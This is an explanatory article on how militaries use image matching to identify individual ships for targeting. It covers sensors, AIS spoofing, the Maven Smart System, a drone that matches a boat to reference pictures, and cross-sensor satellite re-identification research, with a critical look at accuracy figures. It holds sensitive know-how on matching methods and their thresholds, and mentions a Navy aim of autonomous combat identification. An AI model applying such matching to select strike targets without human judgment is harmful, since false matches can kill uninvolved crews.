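# Image matching in military targeting: identifying particular ships, and human oversight of strikes

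## How pictures of ships enter the targeting process

Image matching means comparing a new picture with stored pictures to establish whether they show the same object. Armed forces use it on ships because ships move, can keep radio silence and often look much like others of their kind. A navy that photographed a ship on Monday may have to work out which of several ships in Thursday's image is the same one. The identification can help with rescue or sanctions enforcement, or it can be a step towards an attack. The pictures come from satellites, aircraft and drones, and what they reveal depends mainly on the sensor.

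### What the sensors record

An optical camera records the sunlight that a ship reflects. From above, it shows the hull's outline, deck layout, colours and shadows, but only by day and under a clear sky. A thermal infrared camera measures the heat that surfaces give off, so it works in the dark and shows warm funnels and engine spaces, but cloud still blocks its view. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes that the sensor collects along its flight path, and works at night and through cloud.

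A ship looks quite different in radar and optical images. *Cross-modal Ship Re-Identification via Optical and SAR Imagery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that optical imaging is passive, while synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own pulses, usually with wavelengths of some centimetres, far longer than those of visible or infrared light. The radar image therefore records how strongly each part of the ship scatters radio waves. Steel corners, masts and cranes return strong echoes and appear as bright points, while paint does not show up. *Domain Adaptive SAR Wake Detection* (2025) notes that wakes are detailed in optical images but noisy and geometrically distorted in SAR images, and that a wake detector trained on optical images generally performs notably worse on SAR images. Far fewer SAR satellites than optical ones are in orbit, so users cannot rely on radar alone.

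Ground resolution is the size of the smallest surface feature an image can show. Specialists often quote the ground sample distance instead, which is the width of sea or deck that one pixel covers. This gives only a rough limit on resolution, because a sensor may fail to separate details that are several pixels apart. A frigate 130 metres long and 16 metres wide fills about 13 pixels by 2 at 10 metres a pixel, about 173 by 21 at 0.75 metres, and about 433 by 53 at 0.3 metres.

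Wang and colleagues worked with optical images at 0.75 metres and SAR images at 1 metre. They decided against using geostationary satellites, which can watch one region continuously, because the images are often too coarse to tell individual ships apart. Video satellites offer pixels of about a metre, but each recording lasts a few minutes at most. In practice, a force that wants to follow a ship for days has to piece together its movements from separate still pictures, often from different sensors.

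### Why a ship's own broadcast does not settle its identity

Most merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio, which offers a way to identify them without pictures. They do this through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which automatically sends a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed to other ships and to shore stations. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, sets out the rules in *AIS transponders*. All passenger ships must carry AIS, as must other ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages and cargo ships of 500 or more on other voyages. Crews must keep it running, except where international rules protect navigational information.

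This duty comes from chapter V of SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea. Warships are exempt, though the convention encourages them to comply as closely as possible, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 MF Amendment 1*, British guidance on the chapter. The US regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, similarly exempt American warships that carry approved navigation equipment. Merchant crews may also switch AIS off in US waters when broadcasting would endanger their vessel's safety or security, provided that they report it, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *What is AIS?*

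Even where the law requires a ship to broadcast its position on AIS, nothing physically stops the crew from turning the transponder off or sending a false position, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in an explainer on the shadow fleet, the tankers that carry sanctioned oil. A ship that does not broadcast on AIS, or that broadcasts false data, is called a dark vessel. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, the maritime tracking company Windward counted 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas on 21 April, of which only 74 were transmitting (Fortune, *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem*, 2026). Even a large error in the company's own count would leave many ships without a usable broadcast.

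Going dark is also poor evidence that a ship is hostile. Gulf News' *Ships go 'dark’ in Hormuz as IRGC spurs high-stakes hide-and-seek at sea* reports, again citing Windward, that commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz were hiding their location and identity to avoid attack. A force that treated every dark ship as suspect would also suspect ships that were trying to stay safe.

False broadcasts are harder to deal with than missing ones because they attach a plausible name to the wrong ship or the wrong place. The National (2026) described a vessel in the Strait of Hormuz using the identity of the *Jamal*, a gas carrier scrapped the year before. Shipping analysts call such a vessel a zombie ship. An expert quoted by the newspaper said that a zombie ship will pass most automated checks if its borrowed number is absent from sanctions lists.

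Satellite images can expose a ship's false position, as happened with the tanker *Skipper*, which the US Coast Guard boarded in December 2025. *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026), by the environmental monitoring group SkyTruth, reconstructs its movements. On 5 July 2025, outside interference with satellite navigation made the tanker's reported position circle near an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. A few hours later the track became unrealistic in a different way, which SkyTruth attributes to the operators. The European radar satellite Sentinel-1 passed over at 02:39 UTC on 6 July, and its image showed no ship at the broadcast position, although a hull 333 metres long should have been clearly visible. The image could not show where the tanker had gone, but another group, TankerTrackers.com, sighted it at Iran's Kharg Island on 8 July.

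A false track does not always come from the ship. The BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* reports that Bjorn Bergman, of SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found nearly 100 naval vessels with suspected false tracks between August 2020 and July 2021. One track put an American destroyer four nautical miles inside Russian waters. Bergman used satellite images and other data to confirm that tracks were fake for 15 vessels from seven countries, but he did not know how the data had entered the AIS databases. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes tracks from February 2021 that showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false.

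### Detection, classification and identification

When the broadcast is missing or doubtful, targeting relies more on the image, which can provide information at three levels. Detection means finding that a ship or other object is present. Classification assigns the object to a type, such as tanker, frigate or a named class of frigate. Identification establishes which individual vessel it is.

Suppose a satellite photographs a 130-metre frigate at sea with its AIS transponder off. The software needs little more than contrast to detect the ship, which appears as a long bright patch on dark water, perhaps a dozen pixels from end to end. It also has to distinguish the ship from breaking waves, platforms and small islands. At this point an analyst knows that something is there and roughly how big it is.

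To classify a ship, an analyst or a trained network looks at its proportions and layout. A hull of this length that is only 16 metres wide is too slender for a tanker. A gun forward, a mast amidships and a helicopter deck at the stern suggest a frigate, and the exact arrangement may fit only one class. These parts must appear as separate shapes, so a dozen pixels are no longer enough. *LiM-YOLO* (2025), a paper on ship detection, describes two image collections that researchers use to train such classifiers. FAIR1M has pixels of 0.3 to 0.8 metres, while ShipRSImageNet ranges from 0.12 to 6 metres and sorts ships into 24 classes.

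Identifying a particular ship is harder still because sister ships are built from the same drawings. Length, width and deck layout helped to rule out tankers, but they cannot distinguish sister ships. The differences that remain are changes shipyards and crews have made since, such as an extra antenna, a different boat on the davits or a repair. Many of these are a metre across or less, which is one or two pixels at a resolution of 0.75 metres, and the number painted on the hull's side hardly shows from overhead. Each level requires more detail because the alternatives look more alike, from open water to other kinds of ship and then to near-copies. Evidence from outside the picture can help, for example if all the other sister ships are known to be in port that day.

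The US Navy was trying to automate all three levels ten years ago. *Airborne Computer Vision*, an Office of Naval Research fact sheet for the exercise Unmanned Warrior 2016 off north-west Scotland, describes a project that put a computer on drones and crewed aircraft. The computer searched images for vessels and classified them by size, three-dimensional shape and colour. It then compared each vessel with a library "for positive identification", while parallel measurements fixed the vessel's position. If a vessel met criteria that people had set in advance, the fleet received an alert.

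The fact sheet describes image matching against a reference library in nearly its present form, and the stated research objectives included "autonomous combat identification at sea". It also claims that a fully digital process "eliminates common human errors". It gives no test results, so it is evidence of what the Navy wanted and how the design worked, but not of how often the matches were right.

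### From a detection to a strike

An alert about a ship is an early event in a longer procedure. US forces distinguish deliberate targeting, which plans attacks days ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that emerge while operations are already running. A warship at its usual berth can be a deliberate target. One at sea will often be a dynamic one, and the staff may then have only minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides dynamic targeting into six steps:

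- Find: sensors working to a collection plan detect an object that might be a target.
- Fix: staff direct sensors at the object to confirm what it is and to locate it precisely enough for an attack.
- Track: sensors follow the object without a break, and if they lose it the staff may have to repeat the fix step or even the find step.
- Target: staff choose the intended effect and the weapon, check legal and other restrictions, estimate harm to civilians, and obtain approval to engage.
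- Engage: staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the operator of the weapon.
- Assess: sensors collect information on what the attack did.

The phrase "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess" began with an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force Chief of Staff. He predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) reports that "engage" and "assess" were added later.

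Detection software is used in the find step. Image matching is used mainly in the fix step, where it can help confirm which ship the sensors have found, and in the track step, where it can re-identify the ship after a gap in coverage. Such gaps are routine at sea because satellites pass over and move on. Staff use a match from either step in later steps, for instance when they compare the ship with the no-strike list, but it does not replace the other checks those steps require.

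The doctrine also uses "identification" differently from the sense above. Its combat identification first classifies an object as friend, foe or neutral, then determines the type of platform and, where possible, intent. Identifying the individual ship is not one of these steps. It may help with all three, because a navy usually knows who owns a given frigate. But the answers still depend on what people know about the ship, so a correct match to an old photograph adds nothing if that knowledge is out of date.

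### The Maven Smart System

Much of this procedure is now done on screen. The main current example is the US Department of Defense's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. Such software gathers data and recommends options to people, who formally make the decision. The Maven system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over the leading role.

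The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It distinguishes between Maven and the Maven Smart System, which press coverage often treats as the same thing. Maven is the wider programme, which includes the computer-vision models that recognise objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the platform where officers see those models' output alongside much other data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, has produced the vision models, while Palantir integrates the platform.

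Official statements describe the vision models in broad terms. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the models automatically "detect, identify, characterize, extract, and attribute features and objects in imagery and video", and their detections feed several other platforms. In its brochure, ECS (2026), a contractor on the programme, lists optical, SAR and video imagery among the inputs. NGA (2025) also describes an unclassified store of 1.4 million images, including some from commercial optical and radar satellites, that government, industry and universities can use to train models.

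James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of Maven Smart System users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in the spring that targeting work once took "eight or nine systems". In September he said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

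The department's public demonstrations, Palantir documents and reporting, chiefly a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, show what users see. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone imagery, and each appears in a yellow box. In the demonstrations, a user working in one interface selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can then order the strike and watch its effects. Palantir says that people choose and approve the targets, according to a Reuters story that Income Magazine published in Romanian as *Pentagonul adoptă sistemul AI al Palantir ca program oficial al armatei americane*.

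Press reports describe some details more fully than officials have. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue and recommends a weapon for each target. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven helped locate surface vessels in the Red Sea, but that in tests it recognised objects less reliably than human analysts did.

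A system can locate a ship without establishing which ship it is. Neither NGA nor CSIS describes a function that compares a ship with a library of individual hulls, as the Navy's 2016 project did. NGA's word "identify" could refer to such a function or only to naming a ship's type. Maven is good evidence that computer vision now supplies candidate targets on a large scale, but there is little public evidence that it matches individual ships.

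Language models, which work mainly on text, came later and do a different job. They run through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, and company documents reviewed by CSIS describe tools for querying uploaded documents and building assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections already made by computer-vision software, and can help analysts develop courses of action.

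CSIS names Anthropic's Claude as the model that had powered these functions, and cites press reports that US forces used it through Maven in the war with Iran. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, also describes that use as reported. It describes separate tools for tasks such as spotting and classifying objects, ranking courses of action and estimating collateral damage, each automated to a different degree, and rejects the idea of an algorithm that turns raw data into an approved target. Claude's place in the system has since become uncertain because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court.

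## Matching a vessel to reference pictures

The US Navy's 2016 project compared vessels with a picture library, but its fact sheet gave no test results. Researchers at the University of Zagreb have since built a civilian system on a similar principle and published their method and results. *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan, 2025) describes a drone that received two pictures of a boat and had to find that boat among similar ones.

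The drone was part of the winning entry in the MBZIRC 2023 Maritime Grand Challenge, a robotics competition off Abu Dhabi. According to KAIST, a South Korean university, 52 teams from 28 countries took part, and the mission was to recover illegal cargo from fleeing vessels. ASPIRE, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, organised the competition. Its chief executive, Arthur Morrish, described the challenge as civilian in the Global CIO Forum interview *MBZIRC Maritime Challenge is focused on search and identification in civilian arena*.

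The drone had to search about ten square kilometres of sea without satellite navigation. The boat was moving, and the team had no last known position for it. All the image processing ran on a small computer aboard the drone, so the team needed light, fast methods.

### Finding the boats and removing the sea

Each camera image goes first to YOLOv8s, the small version of a widely used neural network for finding objects. It draws a box around every vessel and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score covers only whether the box contains a boat, so a decoy can score as highly as the target. The software has not yet used the reference pictures at this stage. It then discards boxes that are far too small or too large.

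Barisic Kulas and colleagues trained the detector on 24,858 images, about three-quarters of them real and the rest computer-generated. Nearly a third of the images came from three collections the team made specifically for the model of boat in the competition. The matching step needed only two pictures of the target, but the detector had been trained on thousands of pictures of that model, an advantage it would lack in a search for an unfamiliar vessel.

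The viewpoint of the training pictures may matter too. The team compared its detector with an identical network trained only on pictures taken from other boats. It scored both on mean average precision, which rises towards 1 as a detector finds more boats with fewer false alarms. In a strict version that also rewards tight boxes around the boats, the full detector scored 0.773 and 0.817 on two sets of competition footage, while the other network scored 0.517 and 0.558. The paper attributes the difference to the aerial pictures, but the full training set was also almost four times as large and included the competition's boat, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of viewpoint.

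The software next separates the boat from the surrounding water so that the water doesn't affect the comparison. For the two reference pictures, the team did this before the flight with the Segment Anything Model, a large neural network that traces the outlines of objects. That model was too slow to run on the drone, so in flight the software deletes every blue pixel, which is probably sea, and every white one. It deletes white pixels because the later colour comparison relies on hue, or position on the colour wheel, and white has no definite hue. If too few pixels remain, the software drops the boat from consideration.

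This shortcut would discard any white or blue boat, so the team turns it off when the report on the target describes one. Grey, the usual colour of warships, has no definite hue either. The filter keeps grey pixels, but the hues computed from them depend as much on slight tints and camera noise as on the paint.

### Comparing distinctive points

Matching starts with local features, small and distinctive patches of a picture such as the corner of a window or the end of a stripe. A plain stretch of hull doesn't work because it looks the same as the hull next to it. The Zagreb system finds and describes local features with ORB, which Rublee, Rabaud and colleagues (2011) presented in *ORB* as an efficient alternative to two older methods.

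ORB turns each patch into a string of ones and zeros, using a technique from *BRIEF* (Calonder, Lepetit and colleagues, 2010). The software blurs the patch slightly to suppress noise, then compares the brightness of two points. It records 1 if the first point is darker than the second, and 0 if not. It repeats this for a fixed set of pairs, 256 in the standard version. Only the order of brightness counts, so the string stays the same if the whole patch becomes evenly brighter. ORB also measures which way the patch is turned and rotates the pairs to fit, according to the documentation of OpenCV, an open-source computer vision library.

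The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of places at which they differ. In an invented example with eight comparisons instead of 256, a patch on the reference picture gives 10110010. A patch on the boat in view gives 10010011, which differs in the third and eighth places, so the distance is 2. A patch on another boat gives 11101000, which differs from the reference in four places. Unrelated strings agree in about half their places by chance, so a distance of 4 out of 8 is not evidence of a match.

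The same holds for full-length strings. Calonder and colleagues extracted about 4,000 matching points from photographs of a wall. Distances between non-corresponding patches centred on 128 out of 256. Distances between corresponding patches were smaller, but they grew as the camera moved further from its first position, and the software then mismatched patches more often.

The Zagreb software compares every patch on the boat with every patch on a reference picture. A pair counts only if each patch is the other's closest match and the distance between them is below a set limit. For each reference picture, the software then calculates the percentage of the boat's patches that have a valid match. The boat is a strong match if the percentage is high for both pictures, and an acceptable match if it is high for one and moderate for the other. The software rejects the boat if the result is below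 a set minimum.

### Comparing colours and applying thresholds

The software also measures what share of the boat has each hue. This set of shares is a histogram, and the Bhattacharyya distance measures how much two histograms differ. Huamán, in *Histogram Comparison*, an OpenCV tutorial, gives the general formula. When the shares in each histogram add up to 1, it reduces to:

distance = √(1 − Σ √(p × q))

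Here p and q are the shares of one hue in the two pictures, and Σ means adding up the results for all hues. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no hue in common.

Suppose the boat in the reference picture is 60% red, 30% yellow and 10% green. A boat in view that is 50% red, 40% yellow and 10% green has a color distance of about 0.08 from the reference. A boat that is 10% red, 20% yellow and 70% green has a distance of about 0.50.

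A histogram does not record where the colours are, so rearranging the colours on a boat would leave the distance at 0. Lighting also affects the result. In Huamán's tutorial, which uses the intensity of colours as well as their hue, a picture was at a distance of 0.24 from its own lower half, but 0.68 and 0.87 from two test pictures with very different lighting.

Each boat has two colour distances, one for each reference picture, and the software uses the larger, which is the stricter choice. It then compares that distance with three thresholds, which Barisic Kulas and colleagues call "certain", "likely" and "uncertain":

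| Colour distance | Feature match required | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Below "certain" | At least the minimum | Target |
| Below "likely" | Strong or acceptable | Possible target |
| Below "uncertain" | Strong | Possible target |
| "Uncertain" or above | None | Not a target |

A boat below the minimum feature match is not a target, however closely its colours match. Above that minimum, a very close colour match is enough for the top label.

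The paper does not publish the thresholds' values, so this example assumes 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. A boat with an acceptable feature match and colour distances of 0.08 and 0.20 is a possible target, based on the larger distance. A decoy at 0.50 is not a target. If glare raises the first boat's colour distance to 0.30, an acceptable feature match is no longer enough, and the software does not identify it as a possible target, even though the boat itself has not changed.

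Looser thresholds would recover that boat but would also let through more decoys with similar paint. No setting avoids both mistakes when some pictures of the target resemble the reference less than some pictures of decoys do. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore has to decide which mistake matters more. ASPIRE's 2021 brochure for the competition, *MBZIRC Maritime Grand Challenge*, lists time penalties for both missed vessels and wrongly suspected ones. The Zagreb team considered false identifications "highly undesirable", which suggests they preferred strict settings.

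### What the tests found

The team labelled the boats by hand in footage from two days at the competition, then tested the system on that footage. Set A has 513 images and includes the target and one decoy. Set B has 996 images and includes the target and two decoys. For comparison, the team also trained a detector to recognise the target directly from many labelled pictures of it.

| Test set | Method | Precision | Recall |
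|---|---|---|---|
| A | Matching to two pictures | 99.57% | 53.97% |
| A | Detector trained on the target | 86.21% | 11.68% |
| B | Matching to two pictures | 99.68% | 99.68% |
| B | Detector trained on the target | 92.84% | 97.25% |

Precision is the share of the software's identifications that were correct. Recall is the share of the target's appearances that the software identified. On set A, the matching method's percentages correspond to 231 correct identifications, one false identification and 197 misses. On set B, the method missed about one appearance in 300.

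A recall of 54% is less of a problem in a search because the drone films continuously, so it can miss the boat in one image and recognise it in another. But successive images in a film are often nearly identical, so the 996 images in set B amount to far fewer than 996 independent trials, which makes the high figures less impressive. The tests also involved only one target, one pair of reference pictures and at most two decoys. The target appeared in most of the images in set A, so the precision measured there is a poor guide to precision on a busy sea where almost every boat is the wrong one.

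The paper does not explain why recall was so much lower on set A. Boats filled more of the image on average in set A (0.65%) than in set B (0.37%), so distance alone is not an obvious explanation. But those averages include the decoys, so the target itself may have averaged less than 0.65% in set A.

The trained detector did worse on every measure, which surprised the team because the detector had learned from far more pictures of the target. Barisic Kulas and colleagues suggest that the boat was too small in the images for the network to find what set it apart, but they did not test this explanation. Their result concerns one detector and one boat, so it does not show how well other networks would do, such as those trained specifically to compare ships.

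The evidence on position is weaker. The software draws a line from the camera through the centre of the box and calculates where the line meets a flat surface at the boat's assumed height above the sea. The camera looks forward at a shallow angle, so a small error in direction moves the calculated position a long way. If the camera is 20 metres above the surface and the boat is 500 metres away, raising the line by a tenth of a degree adds about 23 metres to the estimated distance.

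In the team's footage, moving the centre of the box by one pixel shifted the estimate by tens of metres. The estimates scattered further because the images and the drone's tilt readings were not perfectly synchronised. The paper calls the method effective at over 300 metres, which may be fair for sending another vehicle to look. It plots the scatter for set B, where the drone was on average 281 metres from the target, but does not give the error in metres against the boat's true position.

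### The failure at long range

Barisic Kulas and colleagues report reliable identification at up to 500 metres, but they also show a case where the boat was too far away. The image in the box was small and blurred, and the software found no features in it even after doubling its size. Strong light on the boat had also shifted its hue histogram, so the colour comparison could not make up for the missing features.

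Doubling the distance to a boat halves its width and height in the image, which leaves a quarter of the pixels. A boat that measured 80 by 40 pixels now measures 40 by 20. The small details that the feature comparison depends on merge first.

ORB also needs space around each point. In OpenCV's version, the default patch is 31 pixels wide, and the software does not look for features within 31 pixels of the image's edge. With those settings, a box less than 63 pixels wide or high cannot produce any features. The Zagreb paper does not state its settings. Smaller patches would fit a smaller boat, but each would contain less to compare. Enlarging the image makes room for more patches but recovers no lost detail, because the software fills in the new pixels from their neighbours.

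Newer matching software does not easily solve this. LightGlue and RoMa, two methods based on neural networks, can match objects seen from different angles. But according to the paper, they too struggle with blurred, distant objects, and they need too much computing power for the drone.

### What the operator confirmed

When the software identified a boat, the drone sent video to a command centre, where a human operator confirmed or rejected the identification. If the operator rejected it, the system began a new search. If the operator confirmed it, the system moved towards the boat to inspect it more closely and carry out the rest of the mission.

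ASPIRE's brochure says that the operator watches the video and "confirms the nature of the vessel", meaning whether it is one of the targets. For the Zagreb system, the operator had to decide whether the boat on the screen was the one in the two reference pictures. The competition had already settled whether the boat carried illegal cargo and whether the report that named it was right. Because the operator did not have to judge either question, the check could catch a mistaken match but would not reveal an error in the report.

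Under the brochure's rules, the operator still had to choose which items to retrieve from the boat after recognising it.

### What the method assumes

The reference pictures must be sharp enough to contain usable features, and the boat must still look as it does in them. Fresh paint would change the histogram, and a tarpaulin could cover the patches the software uses. With only two pictures, there is little else to compare if one is blurred or outdated, especially when the strongest rating requires a good match with both.

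The drone also has to see roughly the same side of the boat that the reference pictures show. ORB can match a patch that is rotated within the image, but it cannot match a stern to a picture of a bow, because the two have no patches in common. Barisic Kulas and colleagues show one correct identification from behind and take it as confirmation that the system can handle large changes of view. One example is weak evidence, and the match could have depended heavily on the boat's colours, which may look much the same from any side. The 2021 brochure had proposed that drones scan each vessel and build a three-dimensional model to compare with a reference model. That would reduce the dependence on a single view, but the drones would have to get close enough to make the scan.

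The target must also look different from the vessels around it. The software measures resemblance, so it could easily match the wrong boat if that boat is the same model in the same paint. Naval sister ships pose the same problem.

Satellite images also have too little detail. The 130-metre frigate described earlier is about 21 pixels wide in an image with 0.75-metre pixels, so a single ORB patch at OpenCV's default size would be wider than the ship. To recognise ships in such images, researchers mostly use neural networks that learn which differences matter from many pictures of the same vessels.

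## Recognising the same ship across satellites and sensors

Researchers use the term re-identification for recognising that two images taken at different times or by different sensors show the same individual object. To do this with satellite pictures of ships, they use neural networks that turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. After training, pictures of the same ship should have similar embeddings, even if the light has changed or a different satellite took the picture.

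### Training the network and ranking the pictures

Training requires pictures of ships that people have already identified. A common method uses three pictures at a time: one of a ship, another of the same ship and one of a different ship. The network computes an embedding for each, and the software measures how far apart the embeddings are. The usual measure is Euclidean distance. For two embeddings x and y of n numbers each, it is:

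d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

The software then calculates a penalty known as the triplet loss:

loss = max(d(ship, same ship) − d(ship, different ship) + margin, 0)

The loss is zero only if the different ship is further away than the same ship by at least the margin, which researchers choose in advance. Otherwise the software adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to other sets of three. Nobody tells the network to look at cranes or funnels, so it may rely on anything that separates the training ships, including accidental features of the pictures.

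To identify a ship in a new picture, called the query, the software computes its embedding and ranks every picture in the reference library by distance. Researchers call this library the gallery. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the query is a radar picture of ship A with the embedding (2.0, 1.0), and the gallery holds four optical pictures of three ships:

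| Gallery picture | Embedding | Distance from query | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship A, first picture | (2.6, 1.8) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Ship B | (2.0, 2.5) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ship A, second picture | (3.5, 3.0) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Ship C | (5.0, 5.0) | 5.0 | 4 |

The top distance, for example, is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. The nearest picture shows the right ship, so this query counts as a success for rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the nearest picture is correct. Rank-10 accuracy counts a query as a success if any of the ten nearest pictures shows the right ship.

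Mean average precision also takes account of the other correct pictures. At each correct picture, the software calculates the share of the list so far that is correct. Here that is 1 out of 1 at rank 1 and 2 out of 3 at rank 3. The average of these, 0.83, is the query's average precision, and the published score is the mean over all queries. If ship B had come first and ship A's first picture second, the average precision would have been 0.58 and the query would have failed at rank 1. The Zagreb team used a measure of the same name for its detector, but that measure scores boxes drawn around boats.

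Both measures work only if the gallery contains the ship. The software always returns the closest picture it has, so if nobody had ever photographed ship A, ship B would top the list.

### The HOSS ReID dataset

Wang and colleagues needed pictures of the same ships from optical and SAR satellites, but found almost none publicly available. They therefore commissioned images from two satellite constellations, Jilin-1 for optical and TY-MINISAR for radar. Because satellite time is expensive and ships move, they concentrated on ships at anchor and on ports and canals, including Panama and Suez, where one image contains many ships. They called the resulting dataset HOSS ReID, short for Hybrid Optical and SAR Ship Re-Identification.

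The dataset comes from only 43 satellite images, 25 optical with 0.75-metre pixels and 18 SAR with 1-metre pixels, which form 13 sequences of two to five images each. The team manually cut out 1,832 pictures of ships and matched those that showed the same ship. This produced 449 tracks, each a set of pictures of one ship. The team used 361 tracks for training and 88 for testing, and added 163 other ships to the test gallery as distractors that match no query.

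Each of the 88 test ships has one optical and one SAR query image, 176 in all. The gallery holds 593 images, 403 optical and 190 SAR.

Each sequence of pictures lasted between several minutes and a few days, although Wang and colleagues describe the pictures as spanning "extended periods". The dataset therefore cannot be used to test whether the software would recognise a ship months later, after a repaint or a refit. The same quay or neighbouring ships may also appear at the edge of an anchored ship's pictures, so a network could match the pictures from the background rather than the ship. Wang and colleagues published maps of the image areas that most influenced their network, and these highlight ship contours and similar local areas in both kinds of image. This is some reassurance that the network uses the ship itself, but the maps cover only selected examples.

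### How TransOSS handles two sensors

The team's own method, TransOSS, is a vision transformer. This type of network cuts a picture into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list using the others. TransOSS outputs an embedding of 768 numbers.

Optical and SAR pictures enter the network through separate input layers because their pixel values measure different things. Both then pass through the same transformer, which must place them in one shared space for the distances between them to be meaningful. The network also adds a learned set of numbers that marks which type of sensor took each picture.

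The software handles ship size separately because it resizes every picture to 128 by 256 pixels, which could make a coaster and a supertanker look equally long. It estimates each ship's length and width by multiplying the dimensions of the original cut-out by the ground distance per pixel, then feeds both estimates and their ratio into the transformer. The estimates are rough because the cut-outs don't fit tightly around the ships and the satellite images lack full geometric correction.

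Because HOSS ReID offered only 361 ships for training, the team first trained the network on about 56,000 pairs of optical and SAR images from other collections. The two images in each pair showed the same scene, and this training moved their embeddings closer together and those of unrelated scenes further apart. The team then trained the network on HOSS ReID, using the triplet loss and a second task of identifying the ship in each training image.

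The team measured what each part contributed on a test that mixes both sensor types. A plain vision transformer reached a mean average precision of 43.0%. Training on the extra image pairs raised this to 52.3%. Adding separate input layers then raised it to 53.2%, ship size to 55.0%, and sensor markers, which completed the system, to 57.4%. Most of the gain came from the extra image pairs. Probably few of these were chosen with ships in mind, since researchers had compiled them for tasks such as image fusion.

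### Results across sensors

In the mixed test, the software searches a gallery of optical and SAR pictures together. In the two cross-sensor tests, it searches only pictures from the other sensor type. The table also includes a later method called MOS, which Zhao, Liu and Niu (2025), in *MOS*, tested on the same dataset:

| Test | Method | Mean average precision | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
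| Mixed gallery | TransOSS | 57.4% | 65.9% |
| Mixed gallery | MOS | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Optical query, SAR gallery | TransOSS | 48.9% | 33.8% |
| Optical query, SAR gallery | MOS | 51.4% | 40.0% |
| SAR query, optical gallery | TransOSS | 38.7% | 29.9% |
| SAR query, optical gallery | MOS | 48.7% | 46.3% |

Wang and colleagues do not give results for searches within one sensor type. The closest is their mixed test, where the software can succeed by finding another picture from the same sensor. TransOSS put the right ship first about two times in three in that test, but only about one time in three when it had to match pictures from different sensors. The advantage of staying within one sensor type could be larger than this difference, because the mixed gallery also contains pictures from the other sensor, which can lead to wrong matches.

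The cross-sensor results also rest on few ships. TransOSS's percentages fit 22 correct answers out of 65 queries in one direction and 20 out of 67 in the other. There were presumably so few queries because some test ships had no gallery picture from the other sensor. By the same arithmetic, MOS improved on TransOSS by four queries in one direction, which could easily be luck, and by 11 in the other.

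Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result for SAR queries to the smaller amount of detail in SAR pictures. But the SAR queries were also matched against a gallery of 403 pictures, more than twice the 190 used for optical queries, and a larger gallery offers more chances for error. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed to the weaker result.

TransOSS looks much better at producing a shortlist than at picking a single match, because its first choice would usually be the wrong ship. In the cross-sensor tests, the right ship was among the top ten pictures for 80.0% of optical queries and 71.6% of SAR queries. An analyst given ten candidates would usually have the right ship among them, provided it was in the gallery.

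### Why changing sensors is so difficult

Zhao and colleagues observe that networks often rank a picture of the wrong ship from the same sensor above a picture of the right ship from the other sensor. Suppose the gallery in the earlier example also contained a radar picture of ship B with the embedding (2.3, 1.4). Its distance from the radar query of ship A would be 0.5, partly because both are radar pictures, so it would displace ship A from the top of the list.

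Zhao and colleagues found that much of the noise in SAR pictures is in the darkest pixels, so MOS removes these and stretches the remaining brightness values over the full range. During training, it adds a penalty if the optical and SAR embeddings of one ship have different averages or spreads. When it receives an optical picture, it generates several artificial SAR pictures of the ship and blends their embeddings with the original's.

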